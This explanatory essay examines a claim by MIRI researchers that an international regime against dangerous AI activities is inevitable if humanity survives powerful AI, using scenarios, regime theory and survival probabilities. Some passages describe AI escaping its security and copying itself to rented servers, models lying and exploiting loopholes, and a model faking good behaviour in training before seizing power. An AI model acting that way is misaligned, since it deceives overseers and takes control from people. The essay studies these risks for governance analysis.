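# Is an international regime for dangerous AI activities inevitable if humanity survives powerful AI?

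## The claim and its background

In November 2024, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They wrote that "some version of an international governance regime to prevent dangerous AI activities", though perhaps one quite unlike their own proposals, "seems inevitable, conditional on humanity developing powerful AI systems while avoiding catastrophe". An international regime is, roughly, a set of norms, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in some area of policy. So the prediction is that a world that builds very capable AI and survives it will at some point have such rules for AI.

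The prediction is one sentence at the end of the last of three short stories in an appendix called "Hypothetical Futures", which starts on page 142. Only the story supports it. Scher and Thiergart were mainly working on the narrower question of how the American and Chinese governments could check that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI development. They added the stories to explain why that question matters, and described them as plausible but "not necessarily our mainline predictions". They posted the text as a preprint in June 2025 and said the views were their own, not MIRI's. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version, leaves out the stories.

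Elsewhere in the same work, the two authors are more cautious. They write in the abstract that agreements "may be required". They also allow that cooperation between states may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead by restricting exports of AI chips and guarding its models against theft. They reason that Washington could then control the most advanced development through domestic law, "at least in the short term". This is consistent with "inevitable" only if the lead is temporary and domestic control merely delays the need for a regime. The claim therefore depends in large part on how long such a lead could last.

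### The three stories

Story 1 takes place in the late 2020s. AI systems have taken over large parts of AI research, and the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a national project. One advanced system breaks through its security, copies itself onto rented servers and brings down critical infrastructure in a cyberattack that causes hundreds of deaths. Governments manage to delete every copy, but they see the attack as a warning of much worse. Both powers would ideally stop altogether, but each worries that the other will carry on, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs and need a way to check on each other. Actual diplomacy has not gone that far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a summit in September 2026 produced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about serious incidents.

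In Story 2, an American company working with the US government builds a system in early 2026 that can do almost any job a person could do remotely. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other state steals the system. China fears an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI until it far exceeds human ability, and threatens war if American development continues. To avoid a conflict that might turn nuclear, the two governments agree to a mostly one-sided arrangement in which China verifies that American development is moving slowly. China has few chips, so there is little to monitor on its side, and it might receive older American models or a share of the economic gains as part of the deal. The story's date has passed, but it may not be wrong by much. In November 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave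 a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

In Story 3, which ends with the prediction, an American company in the 2030s builds a system that can automate AI development. The company uses it to solve every key technical problem of making AI safe while raising its abilities to a superhuman level. The system is then given the task of setting up global monitoring that prevents anyone from developing unsafe AI while keeping access to advanced AI democratic. Its ideas for this are far better than those human researchers had in 2024. Even so, the monitoring can't be put in place all at once, because it requires trust, political support and years of engineering.

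The claim rests on the last story, Story 3. The accident and the war threat each show how a regime could come about, but without the accident or the threat there would be no agreement. In Story 3, somebody has already solved the technical problem, and the world still needs a regime because one company's safe system does not make another company's system safe. If a world that lucky needs a regime, less lucky worlds presumably do too.

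This argument is weak. Scher and Thiergart stipulate that the superhuman system is used for monitoring, without showing that its owners would prefer this to, say, having it defend everyone against whatever other people built. Their three stories all end in a regime, but that doesn't show that every possible story would. The argument does rest on a sound idea, that knowing how to build safe AI doesn't mean everyone will do it. Scher and Thiergart give reasons for this in another appendix, on safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe). Keeping to a safety case can take many experiments and expensive monitoring, and it rules out profitable uses. For example, a developer whose safety case covers only AI research could not let the same system run a pharmaceutical company, however profitable that might be.

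### Powerful AI, alignment and compute

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "general-purpose" when it can perform a wide variety of tasks, as today's leading chatbots and coding agents can. Powerful AI means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. The MIRI paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence, a still higher level of capability, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

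By late 2026 AI had passed the level of powerful AI in some areas, but not in all. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines long and checked by computer. Lifland and colleagues report an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI.

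An AI system is aligned if it acts on goals that people would endorse, and misaligned otherwise. Alignment is hard because nobody writes a modern system's behaviour by hand. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the system does. Engineers cannot adjust the weights to install a chosen goal, as Scher and colleagues explain, or predict with certainty how the system will act in situations unlike its training. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in the tasks developers give them, despite developers' best efforts to prevent this.

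This is mostly a nuisance in a weak system. The worry is about systems strong enough to escape correction. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who speak of "loss of control" typically mean a takeover by a misaligned and sufficiently capable AI. In one of the versions that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects, a model behaves well during training to win its developers' trust, then seizes power after they deploy it.

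"Catastrophe" in the claim is best taken to mean human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a comparable, irreversible disaster. Scher and colleagues similarly think humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, AI-assisted cyberattacks and even engineered diseases, terrible as these might be, but could not recover from AI that permanently disempowered it. The likelihood of such a catastrophe is disputed. MIRI holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, while many of the experts Scher and colleagues cite put the chance of extinction at around 10%.

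In AI, "compute" means both the specialised chips that AI runs on and the calculations those chips perform. Developers need it to create a model, which is called training, and to run the finished model, which is called inference. Training takes thousands of chips and is usually the largest single demand. Inference takes much less compute for each copy of the model but continues for as long as anyone uses it. Bengio and colleagues report large gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

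Chips also appeal to governments because they are physical objects, which a state can withhold far more easily than ideas. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories making the most advanced AI chips. Most proposals for checking on AI development therefore start with chips, although many of the methods would need years of work before anyone could use them. However, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 top-end chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

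### What a regime would have to prevent

Scher and Thiergart don't list which activities count as "dangerous AI activities". For most of their report they use very large training runs as a proxy, because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, but they admit that this measure is highly imperfect.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is more concrete. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict enough that it would have forbidden the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 top-end Nvidia chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

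Limits on training would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without a larger training run. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Research done by AI is the most worrying kind, because once AI systems can conduct AI research, each improvement may speed up the next. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

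Releasing a finished model creates a different problem. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, and a small model will run on a personal laptop. Scher and Thiergart observe that if small models ever become capable enough to threaten a catastrophe, even laptops might need monitoring. A regime that began by monitoring a few hundred large buildings would then have to extend into private homes, so it matters a great deal whether controls arrive before or after dangerous models spread.

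The argument for an international regime depends on risks crossing borders. An AI system that escapes in one country can copy itself to servers in another, as in Story 1, and human extinction would affect every country. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a "barrel effect", in which a gap in one country's regulation can become a risk to the whole world, just as a barrel's shortest stave limits how much water it can hold.

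Incentives make the problem worse, because a country that develops advanced AI keeps most of the benefits while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. Each country may therefore find it worthwhile to continue even where all of them would do better to stop together. A pause by only a few countries would only delay the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would likely catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses about a fast-moving field, and catching up with today's best systems is not the same as building a catastrophic one. Still, the estimates show why Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country.

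### The premises

Scher and Thiergart do not break their sentence down into steps. To work as an argument it needs at least four premises:

1. The danger persists. Once powerful AI is possible, some activities go on being able to cause a catastrophe for as long as nobody prevents them.
2. Only international control contains the danger. Neither a single state or company, nor better defences, nor the good sense of developers can hold it down for good.
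3. States, or whatever bodies succeed them, are able to build that control.
4. The means of building it survive for long enough. Governments can still find the relevant chips and projects, and still have the power to act, by the time they decide to.

The claim depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. If both are true, a world with powerful AI and no regime will eventually suffer a catastrophe, so any world that survives will have a regime. Premises 3 and 4 determine whether any such worlds exist. If either is false, the claim could still be true, but only because no world avoids catastrophe.

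Story 3 depends most heavily on premise 2, but also gives some reason to doubt it. The monitoring in that story comes from a system built by one American company, so the result might simply be rule by whoever controls the system rather than an international regime. The authors' insistence on trust and political support suggests they had something more consensual in mind. They themselves question premise 4, because they doubt that verification methods designed today would still work in a world with superintelligent AI.

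## What counts as an international regime

Whether the prediction is bold or nearly empty depends on what an arrangement between states must do to count as a regime. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, gave the definition that political scientists usually start from. Regimes, he wrote, are "sets of implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of international relations. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers an example of each part:

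- Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. The draft starts from the belief that superintelligence, if anyone built it under present conditions, would kill everyone.
- Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Under the draft, no state may build superintelligence or let anyone within its borders do so.
- Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions, such as the ban on training with more than 10²⁴ operations.
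- Decision-making procedures are the accepted ways of making and carrying out joint choices. The draft has an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, which decides by consensus.

For Krasner, principles and norms define a regime, while rules and procedures can change within it. The parties to the draft would still have the same regime if they raised the training limit tenfold, but dropping the obligation not to build superintelligence would end it, even if inspections continued.

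The expectations also have to last. Krasner excludes one-off agreements and arrangements that change with every shift in power or interest. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on the Korean War, in which the two sides observed limits such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Jervis did not call this a regime, because each side observed the limits only while doing so suited its short-term interests. By that standard, a standing expectation that Washington and Beijing will notify each other of large training runs might be a regime, but a deal between them to postpone one run would not be.

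A regime can survive some cheating. Spies who pose as diplomats or bug embassies weaken the rules that protect diplomats, but their secrecy suggests that the norm still holds. Iran's seizure of American diplomats challenged the norm itself. With AI, tolerating some cheating could be fatal. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is still credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down. They regard even one superintelligence built outside the rules as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. An AI regime could therefore exist by Krasner's definition and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. This is consistent with the claim that humanity will have a regime if it survives, because the claim doesn't say that a regime guarantees survival.

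Political scientists also disagree about whether regimes matter, and Krasner describes three camps. Susan Strange thought the concept was misleading because power and interests determine what states do, and regimes collapse when these change. Oran Young, Raymond Hopkins and Donald Puchala saw regimes almost everywhere because they thought any lasting pattern of behaviour creates expectations and eventually norms. Most of Krasner's contributors took the middle view that regimes matter when states acting separately would produce a result that is bad for all of them. An AI race looks like such a case. But if Strange is right, a surviving world might have an AI regime that wasn't the reason it survived.

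### Treaties, organisations and world government

A regime doesn't need a treaty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a proposal discussed below, points out that states set up the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, without a treaty. The body that manages the internet's domain names is a private non-profit. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits the spread of rockets and drones, is an informal understanding among 35 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Conversely, a treaty that nobody expects anyone to follow would not be a regime in Krasner's sense.

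An organisation is usually only one part of a regime. The International Maritime Organization audits states against its shipping standards but has no power to punish those that fall short. Other states punish them by detaining their ships or turning them away from port. The regime consists of the standards, the audits and the expectation that ports will act on them.

World government goes much further than a regime, because it would place an authority above states. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) notes that even rules that have to be international don't need a global body to enforce them, because sovereign countries can enforce agreed rules themselves. Many treaties work this way. The claim that a regime is inevitable is therefore much weaker than the claim that world government is, and someone who thinks world government is impossible can consistently accept that a regime is inevitable.

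### From a hotline to a joint monopoly

Proposals for governing AI internationally differ widely in what they would prevent. A weak regime consists of dialogue, shared norms, incident alerts or voluntary standards, without verified limits. A strong regime sets binding limits on dangerous AI activities, verifies that states comply, and imposes consequences for violations.

In the weakest arrangement, governments talk and warn each other of accidents, as the United States and China agreed to do in September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compares such steps with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, when Moscow and Washington set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and the two blocs exchanged information about their forces. For AI, governments might tell each other which AI-enabled military systems they have deployed and how much those systems can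 do without a human. This could prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but it would not stop a developer from training whatever it liked.

The Carnegie Endowment itself expected something broader, a "regime complex", in which overlapping arrangements have different members and purposes and no institution is in charge of the rest. Climate policy has one, made up of treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks and a coalition of cities. An equivalent for AI would build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits and promote collective security. Much of it could begin with non-binding declarations, because treaties take so long to negotiate. But nobody coordinates the whole, so gaps open up, and states that dislike one forum can turn to another. A regime complex could in principle contain strict limits on AI, but it could also consist entirely of reports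 and non-binding statements.

Trager and colleagues propose using trade to help enforce standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, for having adequate AI regulation and enforcing it. Countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. The proposal is modeled on civil aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country doesn't meet international safety standards.

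Under the plan, a country could be required to write these trade bans into its own law to be certified. This would help because punishing violators usually takes political effort, which each government would prefer to leave to the others. With the bans already in law, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to work to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that the system could still collapse if a few large markets left and others followed.

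A bigger gap in Trager and colleagues' plan is that it covers only civilian AI. They leave out systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. If the United States and China each merged their AI companies into a national project, as in Scher and Thiergart's Story 1, the most dangerous work might fall outside the scheme. The standards would also be fairly permissive. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, while Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether at that level.

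Belfield (2024) borrows from nuclear institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield's International AI Agency would similarly promote AI, set safety standards and monitor companies and data centres, at first remotely and perhaps later through inspections. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

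Withholding AI chips would put strong pressure on a state because the chips go out of date within a few years, so the state couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. A handful of countries, all American allies or partners, also control the key steps in making them. Belfield and his co-authors estimated elsewhere that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are of this kind, so the burden on everyone else would be small.

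Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, given US-China hostility and fears of espionage. That would still be an international regime, but the American companies' main rivals would be outside its safeguards, held back only by a shortage of chips. Belfield also expects progress to be gradual, and notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. A regime that took as long might arrive too late if AI began to speed up its own development.

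Scher and colleagues' draft is a strong regime by any standard. As well as the limits on training and chips, it would forbid anyone to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations. Before any training run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to disclose its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Member states would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If the Executive Council approved an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

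A weakness of the draft is that the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each power run its own verification, drawing on its intelligence services.

Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and other pressure, and then sabotage the forbidden project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that these withdrawal terms go beyond those they found in past treaties. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The weak arrangements could therefore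 be early stages of a strong regime, though states that take the early steps may not take the later ones.

A joint monopoly would go further still. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one secure international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to train models above a certain amount of compute. Members would enforce a global moratorium on everyone else, partly by monitoring AI chips. This would take much the same verification as Scher and colleagues' caps, but states would also have to agree on what to build together and who controls it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a global project might require an unprecedented level of coordination, and if it succeeded it could become powerful compared with any single member. The regime would then also need limits on the project itself.

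### Hard cases

Some ways of keeping AI under control don't fit neatly anywhere on this scale. Suppose the United States controlled all frontier AI through its own laws, and no other country was able to build any. This control would have global effects, but it would not be an international regime, because other states would be staying out because they couldn't build frontier AI, rather than because of any shared expectation about what they may do.

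If other states could build frontier AI and the United States made them accept limits, those limits would count as an international regime. Krasner cites Young's view that some regimes begin when a stronger party imposes them, so a regime need not be fair or voluntary. American export controls on AI chips show how domestic law can become international. They began in October 2022 as a largely unilateral measure, and allies such as Japan and the Netherlands joined later. Belfield calls the result the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime.

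One way to tell dominance from a regime is to ask what would happen to the limits on AI if the dominant state declined. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) discusses the theory that strong regimes are easier to build when one state holds most of the power, and tend to collapse when power fragments. He objects that the theory doesn't explain why regimes often change later than the balance of power does. If the limits on AI held for a while after American power had faded, that would be good evidence of a regime, whereas their immediate collapse would mean there had probably been only dominance.

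If purely domestic control counted as an international regime, lasting American dominance would confirm the prediction rather than be a counterexample to it. Scher and Thiergart treat domestic control as an alternative to cooperation between states, so it is fairest to judge their prediction by the narrower definition, which excludes domestic control.

Threats between rivals are harder to classify. Suppose neither the United States nor China trains a superintelligence because each expects the other to bomb its data centres if it tries. This arrangement is clearly international, but on Jervis's view it isn't a regime, since each side is only calculating its own short-term interest, as in Korea. Young, Hopkins and Puchala could reply that a standoff lasting decades will produce norms. Krasner finds the same split over the balance of power, the tendency of states to combine against whichever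 of them grows too strong. He sees no regime in Kenneth Waltz's version, where states do this simply because they are under pressure, but he does see one in Morton Kaplan's, where they also accept rules such as not destroying an essential rival.

Kaplan's version suggests a workable test, which is that force can be part of a regime only if it is governed by agreed rules. Scher and colleagues' draft also relies on the threat of force, but it meets this test because it says when members may use force, requires them to explain their aims publicly, has the council review each attack, and forbids other members to retaliate against a justified one. Without a distinction like this, any stable peace between armed rivals would count as a regime and confirm the claim, and deterrence could never be an alternative to a regime.

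The last case is an AI system that enforces rules worldwide. If states agreed on the rules, set up the system and could change it or switch it off, it would be an unusually capable enforcement tool within an ordinary regime. If one company launched it and governments could not disobey it, the rules would be global, but states would have no procedure for making collective choices. If states came to accept the system, it could become an imposed regime in Young's view. It could also be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

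If nobody could ever correct or remove the system, humanity would have permanently lost control, which is a catastrophe in the sense used here. Even if the system were benevolent, that world wouldn't meet the prediction's condition, so it couldn't count for or against the prediction. The prediction applies only if people keep some control over the system. That may be true in Story 3, but Scher and Thiergart never say whether governments could overrule the system or whether only the company that built it could.

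### What "some version of" leaves open

If a weak regime is enough, the prediction had arguably come true before Scher and Thiergart made it in November 2024. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. In 2023, 28 countries at the first AI Safety Summit agreed to commission a shared scientific report. The Carnegie Endowment expected a regime complex to emerge, and its forecast did not assume that anyone would build powerful AI or that humanity would survive it. On this reading the claim is close to trivial. A world heading for catastrophe could also have declarations and dialogues, so they are very weak evidence that a world is safe.

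The claim is very bold if it requires a strong regime, because governments competing for military and economic advantage would then have to accept checks on some of their most valuable facilities in every future that humanity survives. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The Carnegie Endowment thought in 2024 that binding treaties would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term.

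Scher and Thiergart's phrase "some version of" allows either reading, but they describe a regime "to prevent dangerous AI activities", and a hotline doesn't prevent any. They were probably flexible about the regime's form, such as whether it has a treaty or a central agency, but not about its effect. That puts their claim towards the strong end of the scale, without committing them to anything as strict as Scher and colleagues' draft.

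How strict the regime must be depends on the technology. If building a dangerous system still takes thousands of advanced chips, certification and export controls might be enough, provided they covered military projects and China. If ordinary computers become powerful enough to build one, even the draft agreement's limits on chips would fail. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers.

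## What "inevitable if catastrophe is avoided" means

Suppose that "some version of" a regime means one that really does limit dangerous AI work. It is still easy to run together three claims about it:

- The forecast: an international regime will come.
- The conditional claim: an international regime will come if humanity develops powerful AI and avoids catastrophe.
- The requirement: humanity will avoid catastrophe only if an international regime comes.

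Scher and Thiergart assert only the conditional claim. They assume "substantial political will" for cooperation but don't predict it, so their work is consistent with a world that builds powerful AI, never reaches an agreement and perishes. A reader who remembers "inevitable" but forgets the condition comes away with a forecast that governments will eventually agree on a regime, and perhaps takes comfort in it.

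The requirement is harder to separate from the conditional claim. "If we survive, there will be a regime" and "we will survive only if there is a regime" are logically equivalent, because both rule out only survival without a regime. In ordinary speech, though, "only if" suggests that the regime causes survival. The conditional claim could be true with or without that causal link. Nearly everyone who lives to ninety has grey hair, but the hair didn't keep them alive, whereas nearly everyone who is alive ten years after a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes has taken insulin and is alive because of it. In Stories 1 and 2, the regime keeps people alive, as insulin does. Story 3 is partly like the grey hair case, since the company solves alignment before any regime exists.

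Scher and colleagues come close to saying that survival requires a regime. They write that avoiding extinction "would require global coordination" among all relevant companies and governments, and that preventing superintelligence until people have dealt with its risks is "the only acceptable solution". They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, since governments already take strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely. If the chance of extinction without a regime were 10%, that could be an excellent reason to build one. But humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving without one, so the claim that a regime is inevitable if humanity survives would be false.

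The condition also requires that somebody builds powerful AI. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. If their agreement achieved this permanently, the world would never meet the condition, so even a completely successful regime wouldn't count as an instance of the conditional claim. The probabilities below all assume that somebody builds powerful AI.

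### The arithmetic of survival

Let R stand for "an international regime against dangerous AI activities comes to exist" and S for "humanity avoids catastrophe". P(R) is the probability of a regime, P(not R) is the probability that none comes, and the upright bar means "given", so that P(S|R) is the probability of survival given a regime. Bayes' rule then gives the number that the conditional claim is about, the probability of a regime given survival:

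P(R|S) = P(S|R)P(R) / [P(S|R)P(R) + P(S|not R)P(not R)]

The probability of a regime given that humanity survives, P(R|S), is the probability that both happen divided by the total probability of survival, with or without a regime. Calling a regime inevitable if humanity survives means that P(R|S) is close to 1.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, take P(R) = 0.2 and P(S|R) = 0.7. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 200 get a regime and 140 of those survive. What happens to the other 800 depends on the chance of surviving without a regime:

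| Chance of survival without a regime | Survivors with a regime | Survivors without one | Chance of a regime, given survival | Total chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 140 | 400 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 140 | 80 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 140 | 8 | 0.95 | about 0.15 |

The number of surviving worlds with a regime is the same in every row. The conditional claim gets stronger from row to row only because fewer of the worlds without a regime survive. Someone who started at 26% and became 95% sure of the claim in this way would have learned that humanity's chance of survival had fallen from 54% to about 15%. With the other numbers fixed, the claim gets stronger as the outlook gets worse, so it offers no reassurance. It is also very demanding, because a regime would be 99% certain among surviving worlds only if the chance of surviving without one were below 0.2%.

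The conditional probability can also be high because a regime is likely. If P(R) were 0.95, then 96% of surviving worlds would have a regime even if worlds without one had a 50% chance of surviving, and the overall chance of survival would be 69%. Confidence in the conditional claim can therefore come from optimism about governments or from pessimism about surviving without a regime. For a strong regime, it now comes mostly from pessimism, since the political will for one is missing.

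### Putting forecasters' numbers in

Several people have published estimates that fit the formula. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of a few months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company, and under Plan E almost nobody tries. Charbel Raphael reproduces Greenblatt's figures, though he thinks the risk under Plan B is higher. They give Plan A a probability of 5% and a takeover risk of 7%, and Plan D 45% for both.

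On Greenblatt's figures, about 619 of every 1,000 worlds avoid takeover. He rates Plan A as by far the safest course, but only 47 of those 619 worlds followed it, while 248 followed Plan D. The probability of Plan A given survival is therefore about 7.5%, only slightly higher than the initial 5%.

Greater pessimism about catastrophe supports the claim, but not enough to establish it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario, also named "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, reports the group's estimate of a 5 to 20% chance that something like this will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the deal, and thinks that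 loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. If half of the worlds without the deal survive, which is probably optimistic on his view, then 8 to 30% of surviving worlds have the deal. If only a quarter survive, the range is 15 to 46%. The share with any international regime would be higher, because other agreements would count too, including the complete shutdown that the same group calls Plan S.

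The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), is more hopeful about both diplomacy and AI. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop, and about a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Even if a pause removed the danger completely, 40 of 100 worlds would pause and survive, and 48 of the other 60 would survive without a pause, so only 45% of the 88 surviving worlds would have paused. Alexander also sees a 30% chance that AI which spares humanity still permanently curtails its potential, for example by serving a regime with abhorrent values. If those worlds count as catastrophes too, the share of worlds avoiding catastrophe that had paused rises to 54%.

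None of these estimates is close to inevitability. But they all concern a fairly demanding agreement made before AI becomes uncontrollable. A world might get through that period without such an agreement and build a regime decades later, so Scher and Thiergart could still be right that survivors eventually create one.

### Adding time

Whether they must depends on the background risk, the yearly probability of catastrophe while no regime exists. If this risk stays constant at h, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n. At an illustrative 1% a year, a world without a regime has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. Its chance of survival halves about every 69 years. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this "constant hazard rate" model to AI agents that fail partway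 through long tasks.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) points out that any constant yearly risk, however small, drives the chance of long-term survival toward zero, so anything that is to last indefinitely needs odds that keep improving. If AI risk is constant, a world that survives must eventually do something to end it, and an international regime is the obvious candidate.

If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each year, it is about 0.6% after ten years and below 0.01% after ninety. About 82% of these worlds survive indefinitely without ever building a regime. *Survival Strategies* explains this by expressing the total future risk as a number of "years at risk" at the starting level. When risk falls at a steady rate, that number is finite. Here it is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, and a world that faces a 1% risk each year for twenty years has an 82% chance of surviving.

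"Eventually inevitable" therefore requires a risk that does not fade or, strictly, one that fades too slowly. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the yearly risks would add up without limit, and every world without a regime would eventually perish. But about 87% of them would still exist after a million years, and no government needs to plan for a regime that is inevitable only on that timescale. Whether the real risk is flat or falling depends partly on whether defences improve faster than dangerous AI spreads.

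A regime may also arrive too late. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models pandemics with a "time of perils", a dangerous period that the world has a constant yearly chance of leaving. The same approach works for AI. Suppose that each year a world has a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of setting up a regime that ends the danger, and that nothing else can end it. Half of these worlds suffer a catastrophe before they get a regime. Every long-term survivor has a regime, so the conditional claim is true, even though each world starts with only a 50% chance of getting one.

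If there is also a 1% yearly chance that the danger ends in some other way, after which nobody sets up a regime, two thirds of worlds survive and only half of the survivors have one. In general, if r is the yearly chance of a regime and s is the yearly chance that the danger ends another way, the share of long-term survivors with a regime is r/(r + s). The yearly risk of catastrophe doesn't affect this share, because catastrophe reduces both groups of survivors by the same proportion. So in this model, evidence of a higher yearly risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself support the conditional claim. Supporting it requires showing that the danger can't end in these other ways.

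### Why survivors might have regimes

A high P(R|S) could arise in three ways, and they call for different kinds of work.

The regime may cause the survival. If so, raising P(R) from 0.2 to 0.3 in the middle row of the table would raise humanity's total chance of survival from 22% to 28%, and work that makes a regime more likely, such as better verification or faster diplomacy, would be very valuable.

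Survival may instead give a regime time to form, since international institutions take years to build. In that case, pushing for the regime would do little to help humanity survive, and effort should go into whatever keeps humanity alive in the meantime, such as alignment research. Traders on the play-money site Manifold seem to lean this way. In the market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, they bet on the reason for a good outcome. In March 2026 they put 7% on humanity coordinating worldwide to hold back powerful AI, and 5% on a long delay with a tremendous effort at alignment. Three answers in which alignment proves easier than feared, or AI systems do the alignment work themselves, had a combined 45%. This doesn't count against the conditional claim, because traders were betting on what causes a good outcome, not on whether a regime follows. Story 3 would count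 as a success for AI-assisted alignment, even though it ends with a regime.

A competent civilisation may also produce both an international regime and survival. Countries that notice danger early, listen to experts and keep their promises would be better at making treaties and at making AI safe. Alexander relies on a version of this argument. He put the chance of doom at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, and he considers whether a 40% chance of a pause should lower that to 12%. It should if pauses were equally likely in all scenarios and removed all the danger. He stays at about 20%, partly because he thinks pauses are likelier in scenarios with slower progress and more warnings, where alignment would have gone better anyway, and partly because a pause mostly delays the danger.

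If Alexander is right about this, a treaty that activists force on unready governments would do less good than we would expect from how well worlds with treaties fare. It might be more useful to make governments better at judging AI in general, for example by giving them expert staff and reliable incident reports.

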